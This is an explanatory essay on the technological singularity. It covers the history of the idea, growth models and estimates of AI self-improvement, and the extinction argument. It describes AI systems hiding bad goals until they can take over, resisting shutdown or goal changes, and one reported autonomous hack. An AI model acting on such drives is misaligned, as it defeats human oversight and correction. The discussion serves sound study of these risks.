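# Would a Technological Singularity End Humanity or Transform Society?

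## What a singularity is and what it could do to humanity

A technological singularity is a period in which AI systems that are better than humans at improving AI drive technological change faster than people can understand or control it. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and those build better ones still. If the gains from each round accelerate instead of fading, the process becomes an intelligence explosion. The expected result is superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

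Writers have never agreed on what a singularity would do to humanity. Some expect the machines to kill everyone, some expect humanity to survive but be powerless, and others expect an end to disease and poverty. Since 2025, the heads of several leading AI companies have said that the singularity is near or under way.

### How the idea developed

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit or the usual equations stop working, as at the centre of a black hole. The first known use of the word for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of the computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar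 form. He gave the subject one sentence, in which he did not mention intelligent machines or specify which of the two men chose the word.

The idea that a good enough machine could design a better one came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the resulting "explosion" could end in utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

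Good (1965) put the argument in its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

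Later writers often drop that condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) ends the quotation just before it. The shortened passage reads as a promise, but Good made the benefit depend on keeping the machine under control, a problem he expected the machine itself to solve. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping a machine takeover.

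Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to Good's machine. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the modern sense to Vinge's January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote there that once humans create minds greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In a 2001 interview that the entry quotes, Vinge distinguished this idea from von Neumann's. Both men expected a future that nobody could foresee, but Vinge thought the fundamental cause was the creation of something smarter than a human.

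Vinge (1993) spread the idea ten years after the column with the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The essay listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge named physical extinction as one possible result. He also doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

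The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which extrapolates long-run trends in computing and pictures people merging with their machines. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in 2024. Good and Vinge had made earlier forecasts. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

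### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that advances in technology speed up further advances along smooth, usually exponential curves, which makes technology's course fairly predictable. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict a world run by minds more intelligent than humans. Good's school holds that intelligence able to improve intelligence sets off a feedback loop.

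One of these claims can be true while another is false. Computers could double in speed for decades while humans did all the design work, which would be acceleration without an intelligence explosion. Evidence that technology is speeding up therefore does not show that machines have begun to improve themselves without help. A war or a plague could make the future unpredictable without intelligent machines. An intelligence explosion could even have a foreseeable result, if its builders knew the first system's goal and that goal stayed fixed. The strong forms of the claims also conflict, since Kurzweil puts dates on a future that Vinge considers unknowable.

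Chalmers drew a related distinction between loose, moderate and strict senses of the word. The loose sense covers any ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. For example, if the first doubling of machine speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers accepted, but machines might still far surpass humans before reaching a physical limit.

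Chalmers used the moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, and argued for it in three steps. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. Soon after that, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each step assumes that no disaster, lack of will or active prevention intervenes. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

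### A scale of outcomes

Someone could accept all three steps and still not know whether humanity would survive, so a scale of outcomes helps. Chalmers saw four options for humans in a world with AI beyond the human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. They fall on the scale as follows.

| Outcome | What it means for people | Where Chalmers's options fall |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies. | Extinction |
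| Disempowerment | People survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future. | Inferiority in most forms; isolation, if people cannot end it |
| Transformative outcome | Society changes at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and humanity survives with real influence over its future. | Integration, if those who merge with machines remain people; isolation, if people choose it and can end it |
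| Ordinary technological change | AI takes its place among other useful inventions, and institutions adapt as they have before. | None, since all four options presuppose AI beyond the human level |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it takes in the first two rows.

Under isolation, people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, they share a world in which people are the lesser party. Chalmers considered a version in which the machines value human happiness above everything else, but he still preferred to be their peer. Vinge's most hopeful picture has the same problem. People who decline to change are treated kindly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Such a life might be very pleasant, but it belongs in the second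 row because people who only appear to be in control cannot change course.

Integration is the hardest option to place. People would become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading, which means transferring their minds to computers. Chalmers warned that if an upload has no consciousness, the person arguably no longer exists. A world of only such uploads would belong in the first row, however it looked from outside. One of Vinge's informal reviewers objected that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". In that case, a single event could put some people in the third row and leave everyone else in the second.

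The scale also doesn't rank every fate by how bad it would be. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and imagined minds with human-level ability being used as parts of larger systems. Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never comes. Hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and people enjoy very powerful computers that never "wake up". Vinge wrote that this would probably look like a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress.

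"Catastrophic" and "transformative" describe a singularity's results, not its speed. Governments and companies could hand decisions to AI one at a time over fifty years, until nobody was able to take them back, and that would still be an existential catastrophe. A superintelligence could also arrive within a week and leave people alive and in charge, if it did what they wanted. But a slower change would lower the odds of catastrophe, because people would have more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

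### Takeoff, alignment and leadership

Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first breakthrough. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, so a slow one can still be an intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a slow takeoff and considers an explosion very likely. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary work by human researchers might produce a sudden jump before self-improvement does.

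Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Good expressed an early version of the problem in 1959, when he wished to give machines the aim of serving human beings. An aligned system can still do great harm if the people it obeys want harm. Humanity's intentions are also much less definite than one company's.

The leader is the most capable AI system at a given time, or the company, state or coalition that has it. There is nearly always a leader, often by a small margin. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and few leads in history have been that large. A holder that fully used this advantage could become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that can stop any rival from arising. A singleton could be a dictator, a world government or an AI, and it could treat people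 well or badly.

A world dominated by one superintelligent power is called unipolar, and a world where several coexist is called multipolar. Much of the argument about leadership concerns pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Whether a developer can do this may depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

### Statements that the singularity has begun

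In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes two early statements about the singularity. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further, saying, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman had been less sure in January, when he wrote "near the singularity; unclear which side". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, so the metaphor implies that the change is irreversible, but it doesn't explain how the change works or what happens to people.

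By July 2026 Musk and Altman were both saying that the singularity had arrived, Altman on the podcast *Relentless*. Sabri Küstür's news article *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (2026) reports that Altman recalled the idea being lunch-table talk ten years earlier and, at best, a distant dream. Altman described a quiet transformation along "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point, so his claim is about accelerating change. He made the remark days after OpenAI's technology had autonomously hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

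Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest account in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. Clark said that "the singularity is here" and that its most important implication was that all of science would speed up in the coming years (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Clark pointed to AI solutions of long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. In an introduction to the published text, Clark said the world was in the "early stages" and admitted to both narrating events and helping to cause them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more reserved, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

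These speakers all have a stake in how important AI appears to be, and Clark's lecture should be read alongside a document from Clark's own company, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published four months before the lecture, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The two statements can both be true if Clark means that progress is accelerating and AI is contributing to its own development, but they conflict if "singularity" means that AI already carries out the whole process itself.

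Klainerman doubts that any such takeover has begun. Present systems can improve parts of their own learning machinery, but under human direction. Klainerman compares this with the effort to make living cells from ordinary chemicals, where chemists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison identifies the missing step well, but it is weaker as evidence about late 2026 because the systems Klainerman names, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero and the algorithm-writing program AlphaEvolve, date from 2025 or earlier.

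That leaves three questions to check against the evidence. Does the acceleration happen in the strict sense, with AI taking over the improvement of AI and the gains continuing to grow? If it does, do people survive, and how much say do they have over what comes next? And does it matter whether one party leads, or would a close contest between rivals end in much the same way?

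## How explosive self-improvement could be

When AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress can accelerate, hold steady or fade out, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the search for the next one. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this relationship with growth equations and have recently begun to estimate the parameters.

### The basic equation

Let A be the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale. The simplest model of self-improvement is

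dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how fast capability rises. The constant k sets the starting pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly current capability feeds back into progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

If r is below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curve is a hyperbola, and A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The table shows three cases that start at A = 1 with k = 0.5 per year.

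| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 1.56 | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| 1 | Equally long | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 | 20 | Infinite |

After one year the explosive curve is only about a fifth higher than the exponential one, a gap that might not show up in rough data. Eleven months later the explosive curve is almost eight times as high as the exponential one.

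In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that any researcher in the field expects capability to become infinite. A hyperbola can still describe part of its growth well, just as an exponential curve describes the early spread of a disease that later runs out of people to infect.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who published a theory of technological growth in 1995. In Jones's model,

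dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ describes how much progress increases with more researchers. Researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is normally at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. If β is 0, a fixed team raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

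With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress from human research slows unless the workforce keeps growing.

If AI does all the research, the research workforce grows as the technology improves. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software. The amount of labour is then the available computing power, or compute, multiplied by efficiency: L = CA. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text that a language model handles as one unit. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's day of work. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run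 than present systems. Doubling the software's efficiency would raise that to 40 million on the same chips.

Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, this is the basic equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so the exponent r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. This means progress accelerates if the additional AI labour from each gain more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next.

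The derivation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound, since developers could also use the labour to make the systems more intelligent. But more copies of a system do not always help. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

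### Why a true singularity needs ever-shorter rounds

The basic equation treats feedback as instantaneous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether a true singularity is possible.

Suppose that round n takes time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to capability. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

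- The round times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

The condition that total gains be unlimited is easy to meet, since adding 1 in every round is enough. The condition that total time be finite is much harder. If rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total is 2 years and a singularity can occur. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total grows without limit and no singularity occurs, even though the rounds become arbitrarily short. If rounds never get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

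The strict singularity described earlier follows from a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four years.

This corresponds to r = 2 in the basic equation, with λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that adding labour never makes each worker less productive and that ideas never get harder to find. Both assumptions are generous, because chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to sustain the doublings.

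Now suppose that every round takes at least three months. That is realistic for today's largest models, whose training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

| Doublings completed | Speed relative to the start | Time elapsed, no minimum | Time elapsed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
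| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 9 | 512 | 3 days short of 4 years | 5 years |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4 hours short of 4 years | 6 years |

The minimum has no effect for the first three and three-quarter years. After four years, speed is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite, and it then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year. The minimum removes the singularity, but growth is still far faster than anything in the history of computing.

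Growth could also keep accelerating despite the minimum if the gain per round increased. Suppose successive three-month rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Capability rises 32,768-fold in the first year and much more in the second, but it is finite on every date. Ord concludes that growth of this kind, faster than exponential but without a singularity, is the default for a feedback loop with strong returns. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the same result with a different model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research removes the singularity, and the logarithm of capability grows exponentially instead.

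*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, points out that larger gains do not automatically shorten the rounds of self-improvement. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone can make the rounds arbitrarily short. A system can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but such gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. New chipmaking equipment takes decades to develop. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth would be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, then become exponential again at a faster machine speed, and finally plateau.

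### Estimates of the returns to research

Most empirical studies use the letter r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β, which I'll call the returns ratio here.

The returns ratio, λ/β, exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when the exponent exceeds 1. A returns ratio of 2 means doubling research effort eventually quadruples the software's efficiency.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) applied this threshold to automated AI research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They estimate that software progress does not accelerate by itself, so an explosion depends on feedback from AI labour. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulates that feedback with compute held constant and assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. Software would then have to improve twice as fast as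 it does now to keep overall progress at its recent pace.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns ratio in three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so the data in those fields are consistent with either an explosion or a fade-out.

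Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and a researcher at OpenAI, averaged the central estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now after about 17 months.

The value of λ in this calculation is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas duplicated work should push λ below 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same returns ratio lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The conclusion still holds, but only if the ratio is right.

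Paper counts are a weak basis for that ratio. They miss ideas that cross between fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now depend on. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make the ratio too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the ratio too low.

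Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's staff and compute. They put annual growth in software efficiency at 1.1 in logarithmic terms, and their staff and compute figures imply growth in research inputs of about 1.15, so the returns ratio is just under 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. The two results are not independent, because Whitfill worked on both studies, but both are noticeably less explosive than the estimates based on paper counts.

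Cunningham and colleagues then asked how much AI must help with research before progress accelerates without more staff or chips. They found that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived, and this figure appears to be rising. By this measure, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026.

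### The long record of growth

Estimates from a few years of AI research are very uncertain, so some writers look to much longer trends. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) studied population and technology over a million years and found that the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. This is the same kind of loop as L = CA, and it also produces a hyperbola.

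Robin Hanson, another economist, divides the same history into separate exponential periods. *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming sped up growth about 280-fold, and the shift to industry about 60-fold. Another jump in that range would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

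The record shows that growth rates can change enormously, which is evidence against treating the industrial pace as fixed. But it is a weak basis for forecasting, because it contains only two transitions and the figures for prehistoric populations and economies are largely guesswork. Kremer and Hanson also fit different curves to much the same history, and those curves imply different future growth.

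A hyperbolic forecast has already failed once. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted 1,000 to 2,000 years of population data and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date passed last month. Population growth had been slowing since the late 1960s, as people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. AI could restore the link between better technology and more researchers, because a company can immediately turn more efficient software into more AI labour. But we can't tell from the historical record how strong that link would be.

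### What could stop the acceleration

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the broadest case against an explosion. He considers it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it far exceeds human intelligence, and he finds the arguments of Chalmers and others too weak to support it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

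The growth models already include the difficulty of finding ideas, as the parameter β. Thorstad is right that this difficulty can prevent an explosion, and Good was wrong to write that one would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. But the difficulty doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion, because AI labour might grow fast enough to offset it.

Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Players' ratings are logarithms of their odds of winning, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. A true singularity would be visible on both scales, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

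Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained acceleration is harder to meet, because an exponent above 1 today is weak evidence of what the exponent will be after capability has risen a thousandfold.

Compute is the most important potential bottleneck. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not supply more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and checked how the mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, shows whether plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other (above 1) or the scarce input becomes a bottleneck (below 1).

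When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. At that value, labour can replace compute, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β. They also tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour cannot replace missing experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI.

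The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The one-third assumption is a bigger problem for the pessimistic version, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

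Ho and Whitfill considered an intermediate case, in which labour can partly make up for missing compute. Compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so holding compute constant cuts the returns ratio to a third of its value. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

A bottleneck that rules out an explosion can still allow a very large speed-up. Under one formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, software progress could become at most about 30 times as fast as it is now, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At that speed, progress that now takes a year would take about 12 days.

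Progress may also accelerate only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help more with some parts of the work than with others. Suppose that a training process has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The other stage still needs as much compute as before, so the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Other improvements are limited from the start. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in efficiency.

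The S-curve objection is correct that all growth of this kind eventually levels off, but we can't infer from this whether it would do so slightly above human ability or a million times higher. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data, and warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached perfect intelligence.

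The time that physical experiments take is another limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for new technology by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but every agent needed the same time for a test. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 time units when tests were digital and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Much of this difference follows from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test or replace it with a calculation. The simulation is also weaker evidence against an explosion in software, because AI research takes place mostly on computers. It applies better to what happens after such an explosion, because a system could become superintelligent within a year and still have to wait for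 cells to grow and factories to be built.

### Less time and a wider gap

A true singularity is therefore unlikely, and it is uncertain whether software progress could keep accelerating without more compute. But progress could still be too fast to manage. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes. If a serious flaw takes three months to find and repair, AI moving at ten times today's pace would advance in that time by as much as it now does in two and a half years, and the repair may no longer fit the systems in use. Bigger jumps between one system and the next also leave fewer moderately dangerous systems to learn from. A flawed system that helps build its successors could pass the flaw on to all of them.

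The damage is smaller if safety work speeds up as well. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other more easily in computer security, where both are largely digital. They worry more about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

An explosion may come with little warning. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would not prove that a singularity was coming. In Li and colleagues' model, where improvements arrive at random, an observer who knew every parameter could still not date the explosion precisely. As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time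 left.

Faster improvement also turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose two developers are on the same path, one six months behind the other. With Solomonoff's initial doubling time of two years, the leader's systems are 19% faster than the follower's. If speed doubles every three months, they are four times as fast. The follower could narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods, and a compute bottleneck would slow the leader first.

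Growth rates alone cannot show whether humanity would survive, because the equations include labour, compute, efficiency and time, but not the goals of the systems or the people who control them.

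## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

The case for extinction starts with the goals of AI systems. Most of its defenders don't expect machines to hate people. They expect a superintelligence to pursue aims that nobody intended, in a world where people are using the same land, energy and materials. The argument has five premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals are not the ones its developers intended.
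3. Almost any goal gives it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. It can overpower humanity.
5. Humans then die, either as a side effect of its projects or because they are an obstacle to them.

The first four premises lead only to disempowerment. The conclusion that humanity would go extinct also depends on the fifth, so someone can accept the first four and still expect people to survive.

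The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's post on the three schools, defends all five premises. In *The Problem*, its position statement from early 2025, MIRI says it expects extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. MIRI's leaders put the probability above 90% unless governments intervene. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, brought the argument to a wider public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

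A year later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused AI companies of risking human extinction by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman, who considers it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

### Why the goals might be wrong

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

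A superintelligence might not work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a system could plan superbly without the ability to grasp them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and would not lead it to discover that it ought to win.

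However, the thesis is only about what is possible. Intelligence and decent goals could still tend to occur together in the systems people actually build, a point Carlsmith credits to Chalmers.

MIRI argues that the way developers make modern AI is likely to give it bad goals. A training algorithm adjusts an enormous number of parameters until the system's outputs score well. Developers don't write the goals into a program, and nobody can tell from the trained parameters what the goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such models as "cultivated" and no longer "fashioned", according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025). Different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so the developers would not know which one the system had.

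MIRI compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread people's genes, but people did not come to have spreading their genes as their goal. They acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which used to be signs of nourishing food, and then used their intelligence to invent junk food. Similarly, an AI might acquire a substitute for the intended goal that works well in training but fails once the AI has more options.

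The comparison is limited because evolution had no designer watching for bad results, whereas developers can test a system, change its training and try again. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that strong training against visible power-seeking would help a great deal. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object that a model's opacity reflects its complexity and doesn't prove that it has a strategy of its own. They are right, but MIRI needs only the weaker claim that opacity keeps developers from checking whether it has one.

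MIRI argues that testing a system that has no real chance of taking over doesn't show what it would do if it had one. A system with a bad goal has a reason to behave well until that chance comes, so developers would have to get the goals right on "the first critical try". This argument depends partly on the speed of takeoff. A commenter on the version of *The problem* posted on LessWrong, an online forum, argues that three years of work with near-human systems would make the likelihood of a takeover much more complicated to judge. Researchers could spend those years studying systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones.

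### Why different goals could lead to the same conflict

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) described several "drives", tendencies that advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standard it should prevent this. More computers and energy would help it play more, and its goal gives it no reason to leave them to others. If someone changed its goal, it would stop working toward the current one, so it should prevent that too.

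Omohundro also thought that self-improvement would make a system's goals more coherent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep traveling in circles, using fuel without becoming better off by its own standard. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploits them. Removing them produces an agent that pursues consistent aims efficiently.

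Bostrom generalized the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and keeping one's present goals, help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want, and a machine could avoid shutdown for a similar reason, without fearing death.

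There are exceptions. Bostrom's argument that an agent would try to preserve itself assumes a goal that extends into the future, so an agent whose task ends in a minute gains little from surviving longer. Software that can copy itself exactly may not need to protect any particular copy. An agent might even change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner.

Other reasons can also outweigh an AI's reason to avoid shutdown. An AI that wanted above all to follow its developers' instructions would usually have to keep running to do so, but it would let them switch it off when they asked. The third premise is therefore dangerous mainly in combination with the second. If developers could reliably make a system defer to them in this way, its tendency to gather resources would be much easier to control.

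### Whether AI could overpower humanity

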